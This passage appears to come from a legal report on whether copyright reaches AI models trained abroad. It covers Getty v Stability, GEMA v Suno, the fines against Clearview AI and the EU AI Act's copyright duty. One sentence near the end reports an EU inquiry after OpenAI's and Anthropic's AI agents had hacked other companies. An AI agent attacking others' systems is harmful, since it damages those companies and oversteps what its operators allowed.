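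Under English law, liability for authorising an act also depends on where that act takes place. In *ABKCO v Music Collection International* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that someone abroad can infringe UK copyright by authorising copying in the UK. The authorisation right covers acts done in the UK, so a person in London who authorises copying in Singapore should fall outside it.

*Subafilms* does not quite settle the matter for AI developers, because the studio in that case had left the foreign sales to someone else. An engineer who types a command that makes a server in Singapore download a million files is arguably doing the copying herself, and partly at her own desk. The copying probably still happens in Singapore, since copyright controls who makes copies rather than who orders them, but a court that disliked this result would have some room to disagree.

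Stray copies are a more practical danger. Engineers pull samples of their data onto laptops to check captions or debug a program, and each sample is a copy made wherever the laptop is. Under American law, even a small domestic copy can have large consequences. In *Update Art v. Modiin Publishing* (1988), an Israeli newspaper had printed a poster without permission. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, held that if the unlawful reproduction had first taken place in the United States, the copyright owner could also recover for the newspapers printed from it in Israel. Lawyers call this the predicate act doctrine, because the claim to foreign earnings depends on a prior infringement in the United States.

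Applied to AI, the doctrine might let a copyright owner who finds one infringing copy in California claim a share of what a model trained in Singapore has earned. The owner would have to connect the earnings to that copy, which would be hard because a few thousand pictures on a laptop contribute very little to a model trained on billions. The judge might also decide that the laptop copy was fair use. Even so, a careful offshore developer would keep the training data off its machines at home.

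The legal outcome therefore depends on mundane facts that outsiders rarely know, such as which data centre the company rented and who had what on their laptop.

### Where was Stable Diffusion trained?

Getty ran into this difficulty when it sued Stability in January 2023. The law firm Freshfields explains that Getty's training claim could succeed only if Getty proved that Stable Diffusion was trained and developed in the UK. Getty had no direct evidence of this. It pleaded that many of Stability's developers lived and worked in the UK, and asked the court to infer that they had downloaded Getty's photographs onto British computers or servers.

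In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Stability asked the High Court to throw the claim out before trial. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, stated that nobody based in the UK had ever worked on developing or training the model. He said the company's AWS cluster was in data centres in the United States, and the two researchers who used it to train the model lived outside the UK.

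Another Stability witness went through the AWS bills and found that the company had bought processing for Stable Diffusion only in American regions. An AWS customer chooses a region when it buys a service, and the region determines where the data centres are. The witness also said that Stability's office in Notting Hill had ordinary laptops and no racks of the chips used for training.

The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, thought that this evidence would on its face give "strong support" to Stability's account, according to Mondaq. She refused to dismiss the claim all the same. An English court will end a case early only if the claimant has no realistic prospect of success, and it has to consider what might emerge by the time of the trial. Stability's evidence had some odd gaps:

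- **The programmers.** In an interview about Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Mostaque said that the company had taken programmers out of Russia and Ukraine and fast-tracked their residency in the UK. His witness statements did not mention them.
- **The London transfers.** The AWS bills included small charges for moving data between London and three data centres in the United States. Stability's witness was confident that the transfers had nothing to do with training, but he had not yet found out what they were. Getty's expert, Professor Farid, said that they could have contained a large number of images.
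- **The dates.** Mostaque dated the work from late May 2022, and the model came out that August. Farid would have expected at least nine months of development before the final stage of training.
- **The earlier computers.** A confidential plan for moving work to AWS suggested that Stability had previously been using other machines. Its barrister said that these were in the United States too, but he had no evidence to offer.

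None of this showed that anyone had copied a photograph in Britain, but there were many places to look, and the judge wanted a fuller investigation than a preliminary hearing allowed. She sent the claim to trial in December 2023.

The trial took place in June 2025, and Getty dropped the claim for lack of evidence shortly before closing submissions. According to the High Court's later ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Getty wrote in a letter of 20 June that its decision reflected "the impact of oral evidence", presumably meaning that the witnesses had weakened its case. In that ruling the judge formally dismissed the claim, but she insisted that the order record that Getty had pursued it until closing submissions and then abandoned it, because she wanted nobody to suggest later, in the UK or elsewhere, that a court had decided the point.

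The claim probably failed because the training really did happen in the United States, not because the developer was hiding it abroad. The United States was not an obvious refuge from copyright, since American law on training is unsettled and Getty has sued Stability there as well. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Getty plans to use the English court's findings of fact in the American case.

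Still, the episode should encourage anyone who does want to train offshore, because the owner has to prove that copying took place at home, and the developer or its cloud supplier has nearly all the evidence. Getty, a large company with good lawyers, took nearly two and a half years, "at vast expense" in the judge's words, to discover that it could not prove its case.

### Was the model an infringing import?

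Getty also brought a claim under the rules against importing infringing copies in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. This claim did not depend on where Stability had trained the model, and the rules address a practice very like jurisdiction shopping.

Suppose a printer makes paperbacks of a British novel in a country where its copyright has expired, and ships them to London for sale. Printing them there does not infringe copyright. But under section 27(3) of the Act, an imported article counts as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if it was made lawfully abroad. Section 22 forbids importing an infringing copy without permission, except for private and domestic use, and section 23 forbids selling it, distributing it or possessing it in the course of a business. Both sections apply only to someone who knows, or has reason to believe, that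 the article is an infringing copy.

Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was like the paperbacks. It said that making the model's weights had involved storing unlicensed copies of its photographs, which would have infringed copyright if done in the UK, and that people in the UK had then downloaded the weights. Complete Music Update, a music industry news site, points out that if this argument had succeeded, other copyright owners could have used it against AI companies operating in the UK, wherever those companies had trained their models. Stability called Getty's interpretation "exorbitant".

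The judge first had to decide whether a downloaded file can be an "article". Stability argued that an article must be a physical object, and that nobody can import or possess mere information. The High Court of Justice disagreed. Under the Act, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and English courts generally apply old statutes to new technology unless the wording limits them to the technology of their time. If articles had to be physical, owners would lose this protection whenever somebody made and sold the copies electronically.

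The judge described cloud storage as having no physical form, which is wrong because the data sit on disks in a data centre. Her conclusion is still sensible, because a download sends a copy across the border while the disk stays where it was.

Getty lost on the next question, whether these weights were an infringing *copy*. It had conceded that they neither were nor contained a reproduction of any of its photographs, but argued that this did not matter because section 27(3) concerns how an article was made and does not require the article to still hold a copy.

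Getty's best authority was *Sony v Ball* (2004), about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge found that the chip was an infringing copy while it held the data, and remarked that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made". Mrs Justice Smith thought the case helped Stability more, because the chip had briefly held a copy and the model's weights never had. She held that an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy, even if making it required a great deal of copying.

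The judge dealt more briefly with Getty's argument about the purpose of the law. Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, had stressed the importance of stopping people from copying abroad and importing the results. The judge replied that if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have meant to treat it as one. This is close to circular, because Getty had raised the Act's purpose to help decide whether the model was an infringing copy.

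The judge's argument from the word "copy" is much stronger. She found the parties' analogies unhelpful, but the problem is hard to see without one. Suppose an engineer abroad photocopies a textbook, uses it to design a pump and sends the pump to London. If an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, the pump could arguably be an infringing copy of the textbook. Getty could answer that training an image model requires copying images, whereas an engineer can design a pump without photocopying anything. That difference is real, but section 27 doesn't mention it.

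Patent law has a rule for imported products made by a protected process. Rättzén suggests treating trained models similarly, though he thinks this may require revising the copyright treaties.

### How much depended on Getty's concession

Getty's concession makes the judgment a weaker precedent than it may seem. The technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. They thought the main cause was probably that the same picture appears many times in the data or that the developer trains on the data too many times. But there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures, and Getty did not argue that it had.

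Another expert, Professor Brox, compared sizes. The images in LAION-5B, the dataset behind the model, come to about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, which is about 64,000 times smaller. The model therefore cannot be storing all of its training images. It could still be storing a few of them, and a photographer who found her own picture among them would have a case that Getty never put. (A Munich court has already found that a music generator had memorised songs, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports.)

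The developer in Singapore therefore cannot rely on training abroad alone. It also has to keep the model from memorising books, for instance by removing duplicates before training. If the weights contain whole passages, a copyright owner can argue that the company is importing copies of the books. *Getty v Stability* would support that argument because it holds that a file can be an article.

### Downloads and web services

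Getty came close to winning on UK downloads of the model. In case she was wrong about infringing copies, the judge also decided the main factual questions about imports. She found that downloading the model to a computer in the UK would count as importing it, and that there had been many such downloads, perhaps millions. It made no difference whether Stability or its users did the importing, because section 27(3) requires only that somebody has imported the article or proposes to. Stability had also distributed later versions itself through Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. After the trial, Stability accepted that it had the necessary knowledge if Getty's reading of the Act was correct.

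Customers of DreamStudio, Stability's web service, never receive the model's weights. Getty accepted that using the service imports nothing, and the judge said that such services could never amount to this kind of infringement, however she interpreted the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) observes that even if Getty had won, Stability and other developers would still have been free to supply web-based versions to people in the UK.

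For anyone hoping to stop offshore training, this may matter more than the point Getty lost. Companies sell many of the most capable models only as online services and never publish the weights. The import rule could not apply to those companies as long as they kept their servers abroad. It would mainly affect developers who publish their weights and companies that put a copy on a British server, perhaps to give customers faster answers. It would do little for authors and photographers, and it would give developers a reason to stop publishing their models.

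### The appeal

The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. The judge considered the meaning of "infringing copy" to be a question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and one that no court had previously considered for an AI model. She allowed all of Getty's grounds to go forward, without saying that each had a real prospect of success. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the limited findings of trade mark infringement over Getty's watermarks.

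The appeal depends on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Tobitt (2025) in the trade publication Press Gazette, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’ that fails to create precedent*. Getty argues that the phrase covers a model that has never contained a copy, if making the model involved copying. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. The firm Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, described the appeal as an attempt to have Stability found liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK. The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened on offshore training. Stability replied that this was a matter for Parliament. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

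Stability's reply has some force. Parliament did not have trained models in mind when it passed the Act in 1988, and a ruling for Getty could affect much other software. The government has also been considering what the law on AI training should be, and it is better placed than a court to weigh photographers' interests against developers'. But Parliament did decide in 1988 that people should not escape British copyright by manufacturing abroad, and Getty can fairly say that it is asking the court to apply that decision to a new product.

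If the Court of Appeal upholds the judgment, the British developer can train in Singapore and sell its model at home, as a download or a web service, as long as the weights contain none of the books. If Getty wins, the developer would take a serious risk by offering the download, but it could still serve British customers from a data centre in Singapore.

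## Can a court or regulator reach training that took place in another country?

A court can rule on training that took place abroad. On 31 July 2026, a court in Munich ordered the American company Suno to stop copying six songs in the United States to train its music generator. Making a company obey such an order is much harder, because a German court cannot enforce it in the United States by itself.

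### Six songs and a music generator

GEMA, a German collecting society, sued Suno, which is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. GEMA licenses music and collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. Suno's service turns a written request into a finished recording within seconds. The case concerned the music, but not the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5".

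Unlike Getty, GEMA had no difficulty establishing where the model was trained, because both sides agreed that it was in the United States. The Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), found that Suno had used millions of complete recordings, including the six songs. Suno took the songs from YouTube by getting around the "rolling cipher", which hides a file's real address to stop people downloading it.

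To find out what the model had retained, GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop", but no melody, chords or rhythm. They entered 338 prompts, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos", and gave the court one recording for each song. The judges played the originals and Suno's versions in the courtroom and recognised all six songs.

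Suno argued that lyrics determine much of a song's rhythm and melody, so GEMA had provoked the results. The judges replied that people can set the same words to different tunes, and that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer a model towards a particular answer. Their reply is convincing on whether GEMA provoked the results. But GEMA submitted only the clearest example of each song, so its evidence shows that the model could reproduce the songs, not how often it did.

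### How a German court came to hear an American claim

A German court can normally hear a claim against a foreign company over a wrong committed in the court's district. Suno objected to the court hearing the claim about training, but not the claims about its conduct in Germany.

The court relied on section 131 of Germany's law on collecting societies. Its first paragraph assigns a society's infringement claims to the court for the place where the infringement happened or where the infringer is based. If several disputes with the same infringer would belong in different courts, the second paragraph lets the society bring them all in one.

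These are rules about which German court hears a case. Germany has no separate code for suing defendants from outside the EU, so its courts also use such rules to decide whether they can hear an international case. The Munich court could hear GEMA's claims about infringements in Germany, so on this reading it could also hear the claim about training in the United States.

The legislature had a narrower problem in mind, and its explanatory notes from 1962 give the example of an event organiser who travels from town to town, playing music without permission in each. Suno said that the rule did not cover events in another country. The judges answered that the legislature had chosen general words, which do not require every infringement to take place in Germany.

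The judges also found no conflict with international law, which lets a state make rules and hear cases about conduct abroad if that conduct has a genuine link to the state. They found that link in the "protective principle", which lets a state act against threats to its important interests. This is an odd use of the principle, whose usual examples are threats to the state itself, such as forging its currency. They had a better fallback argument, which was that GEMA is based in Germany, most of the songwriters are German, and the infringements in the two countries are closely connected.

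The result surprised specialists in conflict of laws, the field concerned with which country's courts and laws govern a cross-border dispute. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that a court with this kind of limited jurisdiction over a foreign company would normally decide only on infringements in its own country. After the March hearing, Lutzi (2026) wrote in *Muscles from Munich* that applying section 131 internationally would create a "clearly exorbitant" right for collecting societies to sue at home. But Lutzi thought such a right might be justified because German law regulates the societies heavily, for example by requiring them to grant licences on appropriate terms.

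The court cited Lutzi in support of that justification and concluded that its jurisdiction was not excessive. The argument explains why a collecting society might deserve an easier route to court than other claimants, but it explains less well why an American company should have to defend in a Munich court what it did in America.

Other claimants cannot use this route. A publisher or photographer suing alone over foreign training would have to rely on the ordinary rules on jurisdiction. One of those rules allows a suit against a foreign defendant that has property in Germany, but Germany's highest civil court also requires a sufficient connection to the country.

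### American law in a Munich courtroom

The court applied American copyright law to the copying during training, and German copyright law to the storage of the songs in the model in Germany, the offer of the service there, and the recordings the service produced. Accounts of the case differ on which country's law the court applied, although the judgment is clear. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's summary, agrees with the judgment about the copying during training.

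The court divided the case this way because of an EU regulation, Rome II. Under it, courts in intellectual property disputes must apply the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. GEMA was asserting the songwriters' American rights over what Suno did in America. The court used German law only to decide whether the songwriters had validly transferred their rights to GEMA.

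Suno lost on this part of GEMA's claim because the judges thought it had broken American law. They did not hold that a developer must follow German copyright law when it trains abroad. If Suno had trained in a country that permitted the copying, the same reasoning would have led the judges to apply that country's law, and this part of the claim should have failed.

Suno argued fair use, relying on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two Californian rulings in favour of AI developers. The judges distinguished both rulings because the authors who sued had not shown that the model gave users substantial parts of their books. The judge in *Bartz* had also said that infringing outputs would make a different case.

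The Munich judges accepted that training a music generator can in general be transformative. But they found that Suno's model had produced recordings substantially similar to the originals and served much the same commercial purpose. They also held it against Suno that it had knowingly bypassed YouTube's protection.

The court refused Suno's request for an expert on American law. The judges did their own research, partly in the library of a Max Planck Institute in Munich. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that 31 of the judgment's 137 pages are on American law and says the court showed a solid understanding of it, though others already dispute the court's conclusion on fair use.

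The most debatable step is using the outputs to judge the training. Suno copied millions of recordings to build a tool that can make new music, and the court assessed its copying of six of them by what GEMA had got the tool to produce. An American judge might instead ask what the training as a whole was for, and treat the similar outputs as separate infringements. However, the Munich view has some support in *Kadrey*, where the judge wrote that a model able to generate significant portions of a book would threaten the market for that book.

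### When the model is itself a copy

The German part of the case may matter more to developers, because it does not depend on where they train. It builds on *GEMA v OpenAI*, which the same chamber decided in November 2025. In that case, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this memorisation was copying under German law. GEMA did not ask the court to rule on training in the United States. That decision is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

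In the Suno case the court set out its reasoning in steps:

1. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixing of a work from which people can perceive it, directly or with the help of a device.
2. The form does not matter. An MP3 file throws away much of the original recording and is still a copy, and some image files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file.
3. Suno's weights sit on a server, and a user with a simple prompt can hear the songs. The songs are therefore fixed in the weights, even though nobody can point to the numbers that hold "Rasputin".
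4. Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, which it used to give German customers faster responses. It had therefore made copies in Germany.

Suno objected that its weights were too small to store even 1% of the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant because GEMA had to show only that the weights contained six songs. They also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not apply. In their view, it covers copies made to prepare works for analysis, not copies that remain in the finished model. Suno had also lacked lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's protection.

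The English judgment in *Getty v Stability AI* seems to support the opposite conclusion, but Getty had conceded that the weights contained no copies of its photographs, whereas GEMA had evidence of six recognisable songs. Similar evidence might have helped Getty considerably.

Outsiders can also investigate memorisation more easily than where a model was trained. A songwriter can test a music generator herself, though she may have to enter the same prompt 176 times.

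A developer could respond by keeping its weights out of Germany. Suno told the court after the hearing that it no longer had any weights there. The judges refused to consider this statement because it came too late, and said it would not have been enough without a binding promise backed by a penalty. A developer that had never used German servers would have a better defence against the claim about copies in the model.

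A developer that kept its model's weights outside Germany would still face the rest of the case, because the other two claims don't require the weights to be there. The court held that Suno communicated the songs to the public in Germany by offering a service through which people there could hear them. It also held Suno responsible for the copies that users' devices make when they play the recordings.

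These claims help only the owners of works that a model can reproduce. If a song influenced the weights without leaving a recognisable copy, its writer has no claim on this ground, and whether the developer needed her permission still depends on the law of the country where the model was trained. For most of the millions of recordings in Suno's training data, nobody has shown that the model contains a copy.

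### What the court ordered

The court prohibited Suno from:

- copying the six songs in the United States to train a music-generating model
- storing them in the weights of such a model in Germany
- communicating them to the public in Germany through the service
- copying or communicating adapted versions like the recordings GEMA had obtained.

Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000 or lead to detention of up to six months. Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used four of the songs and what it earned from them, and pay damages for those four. The amount of damages has not yet been settled. These disclosure and damages orders don't cover "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" because only two of their three writers had signed the relevant agreement with GEMA. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the result in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* newspaper at Suno's expense.

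GEMA lost on one point, its claim that Suno was "making available" the songs, which in copyright law means letting people access a work whenever they choose. The judges thought that a user who might need 176 attempts could not do that, so they relied on the broader right of communication to the public.

The law firm CMS said the judgment was not yet final. GEMA can enforce it provisionally, but must first put up security in case a higher court reverses it, including €150,000 for each of the four prohibitions.

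The training order covers only six songs, and it does not require Suno to destroy its existing models or to train new ones from scratch. Suno could comply by leaving the songs out of future training data or by buying a licence.

### Would an American court enforce the order?

If Suno ignored the order, GEMA could ask an American court to enforce it. The United States and Germany have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not cover this one even if the United States ratified it, because it excludes intellectual property. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on state law, which treats the parts of the judgment differently.

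Damages are the part GEMA has the best chance of enforcing. Massachusetts, like most states, has a statute that lets its courts enforce foreign money judgments. GEMA would first need the German court to set the amount. It would also have to show that the German court had proper jurisdiction over Suno. This should be easier for the infringements in Germany, for which Suno did not contest jurisdiction, than for the training.

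Such statutes exclude fines and penalties. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy*, a French court had ordered an American art publisher who continued to reproduce photographs of Picasso's works to pay €2 million. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that the award was not a penalty, partly because the money went to the copyright owner. In 2022 it rejected the argument that enforcing the award would offend American public policy on fair use. The German fines of up to €250,000 go to the state, so an American court would probably regard them as penalties and refuse to collect them.

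The order to stop copying songs in the United States is the least likely to be enforced. The money-judgment statutes do not cover it, so an American judge could enforce it only as a matter of comity, the discretionary respect courts show each other's decisions. American judges have been reluctant to do this when a foreign order governs what a company does in the United States. After Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States in 2017.

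GEMA could answer that the Munich court applied American law, so its order cannot conflict with American policy. But that argument could easily work against GEMA, because a judge in Boston would be adopting a German court's answer to a question of American law that the Supreme Court has not settled, about conduct in the judge's own state. The judge would more naturally tell GEMA to sue in Massachusetts, as several large record companies did in 2024 over Suno's use of their recordings.

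### What Germany can do without American help

The German court can fine Suno in Germany for copying in the United States, so the training order has some force even if no American judge ever reviews it. GEMA would have to prove a breach, and the authorities would then need to find Suno assets to seize.

Suno hosts its website in the United States and rents its German servers from another company, so it may own little in Germany. But it sells subscriptions for $10 or $30 a month, and German courts can attach money that someone in Germany owes to a debtor. That might include subscription payments held by a payment company. EU rules also allow creditors to enforce a German civil judgment in the other member states without a separate approval procedure, even when the German court took jurisdiction on grounds that other countries consider excessive.

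German law also allows copyright owners to ask for an order requiring internet providers to block a website, but only as a last resort, after reasonable attempts to act against the operator or its host. A block would keep many Germans from using Suno but wouldn't change how it trains its models.

Suno's strongest reason to obey is that it wants German customers. The court pointed out that Suno could avoid the prohibitions by taking a licence, which may be cheaper than losing the market. If Suno left Europe altogether, Germany would have very few ways left to enforce the order about training in America.

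### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company in New York, shows what can happen when a business has already left the jurisdiction. Clearview collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and converted them into numerical descriptions that a computer can compare. Its customers, mainly police forces, upload a photograph and receive matching pictures. Clearview did not get consent from the people in the photographs, many of whom live in Europe.

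The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to some companies with no office in the EU, including those whose use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. Europe's regulators therefore had a clearer legal basis for acting against a foreign company than GEMA did, and five of them fined Clearview between 2022 and 2024.

| Regulator's country | Year | Fine |
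|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries fined Clearview a total of about €96 million. None had announced collecting any of it by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Clearview argued that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

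Clearview went to court over its fine only in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal overturned the penalty because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities the law did not cover. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for foreign states did not extend to a private company selling them a service, and that collecting and sorting people's images by computer for possible later use could count as monitoring their behaviour.

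The Upper Tribunal decided that the UK regulator had jurisdiction over Clearview, although the company was based abroad and had stopped serving British customers. The decision did not make Clearview pay the fine, which the regulator had imposed more than three years earlier. The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. Even if the regulator wins, it will have to find money within reach of a British court or persuade an American court to collect a foreign penalty.

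Regulators have had more success with people and organisations in their own countries. In 2021 Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines, and said it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. Personal liability might matter to a director who wanted to visit Europe, even if the company had no assets there.

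American courts had much less difficulty with Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to give most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its database of faces. In 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people suing Clearview a claim to 23% of the company's value.

Clearview is an extreme case, because it had almost nothing in Europe to lose. Large AI developers have European offices, staff and paying customers, so a regulator could collect a fine from them in the ordinary way. Suno falls between the two. A developer that trains abroad, keeps its assets abroad and does not sell in the country concerned could ignore a ruling for years, as Clearview has done.

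## Can a country make foreign training meet its own rules before a model is sold?

A country can require this because it controls its own market, even when it has no power over a data centre abroad. The EU, for example, bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, and companies cannot avoid the ban just by testing outside Europe. This kind of rule, called a market-access condition, bars a product from sale unless its maker met certain requirements, wherever the product was made.

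The EU's AI Act comes close to making copyright compliance a condition of access to the EU market. Lawyers disagree about how much the Act requires of a developer that trained its model abroad, and the EU's highest court has not ruled on this.

### What the AI Act says about training abroad

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". In particular, it must identify and comply with the opt-outs that rights holders make under the EU's exception for text and data mining. The article is binding, but it contains no reference to where the training took place.

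The European Commission's *Recital 106* page states that a provider should meet the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. This one aims to keep competition fair, since a developer could otherwise gain an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules. Rättzén points out that this is a different aim from helping authors enforce their rights.

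Recitals help courts interpret a law, but only its articles are legally enforceable. *All AIs on the EU* (2025), a journal article on the Act's copyright rules, notes that the Act's only explicit statement about foreign training is in a recital.

A company can lawfully train a model in Singapore on the news archive from the earlier example, despite the publisher's opt-out. But if it then offers the model to customers in Paris, Recital 106 implies that it should have respected the opt-out.

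The duty covers only general-purpose models, so a developer whose model only transcribes speech does not have to comply. It also does not cover organisations that only compile datasets, as LAION did for Stable Diffusion. Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that a company that keeps a model for research or internal use is largely exempt, because the duty depends on a release.

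### The Code of Practice

An instruction to have a policy leaves a lot open. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and then use to show that they comply with the Act. The text of its copyright chapter is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. Signatories commit to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date, implement it and make particular staff responsible for it
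- respect paywalls when crawling the web, and skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers
- obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs
- take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material unlawfully
- give rights holders a contact point and deal with their complaints.

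Read literally, Article 53 requires only that a company have a policy. Rättzén asks what would happen to a company that wrote an excellent policy and then ignored it. The Code fills this gap for its signatories, who promise to implement their policy and would breach the Code by ignoring it.

The chapter doesn't mention training abroad. Earlier drafts cited Recital 106 or implied more clearly that signatories would apply the rules outside Europe, but those passages were gone by the third draft. Quintais thought that draft could be read as either including or excluding conduct outside Europe. The final wording puts no geographical limit on the crawling commitments, so a signatory that ignored robots.txt while crawling from Singapore would seem to be breaking its commitment.

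The crawling commitments apply only to crawlers that the company runs or has others run for it. They do not cover a ready-made dataset downloaded from an independent organisation or 100,000 printed books scanned in Singapore. The general duty in Article 53 might still cover both.

The Commission also issued guidelines in July 2025, which deal with two problems Rättzén had raised the year before. One was that a developer might avoid the Act by supplying its model only to a company outside Europe, which would build it into a chatbot and sell the chatbot in the EU. The developer would then never have placed the model itself on the EU market. Under the guidelines, the developer normally still counts as the provider. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company selling the chatbot takes on the provider's duties.

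Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they need not retrain these models where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gap in compliance. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but courts do not have to follow them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright part an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 53. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the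 Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, supervises both signatories and non-signatories.

### Does the Act extend copyright law abroad?

Scholars disagree about what the Act lets anyone do if the publisher of the news archive finds out that the company trained a model on it in Singapore.

Some argue that EU copyright law now applies to the copying in Singapore. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga write, in a paper Quintais quotes, that the EU's copyright directives "acquire direct effect" against companies outside the EU. Eleonora Rosati, another copyright scholar, reasons that European law can govern the whole process because copying is an essential step in producing a model that people in Europe then use. Quintais answers that EU law treats copying a work and supplying a finished model as separate acts, and that selling the model in Paris does not mean the copying happened there.

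Quintais is right about this. If the Act had extended copyright itself, the publisher could sue for infringement, but the Act's own remedies are administrative. The publisher can complain to the AI Office, and any fine goes to public funds. On the other side, Rättzén points out that the training-data summaries the Act requires are partly meant to help copyright owners enforce their rights, which would seem odd if owners had no rights to enforce. But a summary is still useful to an owner whose work was copied in Europe, or whose work the model reproduces there.

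Quintais goes further and argues that the company in Singapore has no duty to respect the opt-out. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that law does not apply to copying in Singapore. A company that obeyed Singapore's law has therefore broken no rule, and a recital cannot add an obligation that the article lacks. Quintais wrote the paper for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google, and states that the research was academically independent.

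A position between these two is more convincing. The publisher cannot sue over the copying in Singapore, but the AI Office can act against the company for breaching the AI Act. Rättzén finds support for this in the binding text, because Article 53(1)(c) has no territorial limit and the Act expressly covers providers based outside the EU. The article's wording also supports it. Developers must comply with "a reservation of rights", which is a statement the publisher has made, for instance in a file on its website, and it is the same whichever country the crawler runs in. If the article is ambiguous about foreign training, Recital 106 resolves the ambiguity, which is a normal use of a recital. Quintais's reading would also mean that the duty required little of companies that train outside Europe, although Recital 106 is about those companies.

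Some scholars have suggested a compromise in which the duty applies only if the developer copied from websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work, because many websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world to load faster. A developer may therefore not know which server its crawler reached.

The Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. Szpunar discusses protection against training outside the EU only in the part of his Like Company opinion that covers training, and he advised the Court not to decide that issue.

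### Enforcement since August 2026

The copyright duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its remit includes copyright policies and training summaries (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*).

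The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices") reported that the requests covered copyright as well as cybersecurity and safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies that received them.

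The AI Office does not appear to have announced a fine or a sales ban over copyright by early December. Its best-known inquiry so far concerns safety. In October it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in that case too.

The AI Office could use the training summaries to start checking whether developers comply with copyright rules. Developers must name their crawlers, say when they collected the data and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. If the list includes a newspaper that has opted out, the AI Office has a reason to ask why, whether the crawler ran inside or outside the EU. To fine the developer, the AI Office would still have to defend the disputed reading of Article 53 in court.

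### Proposals for a stricter rule

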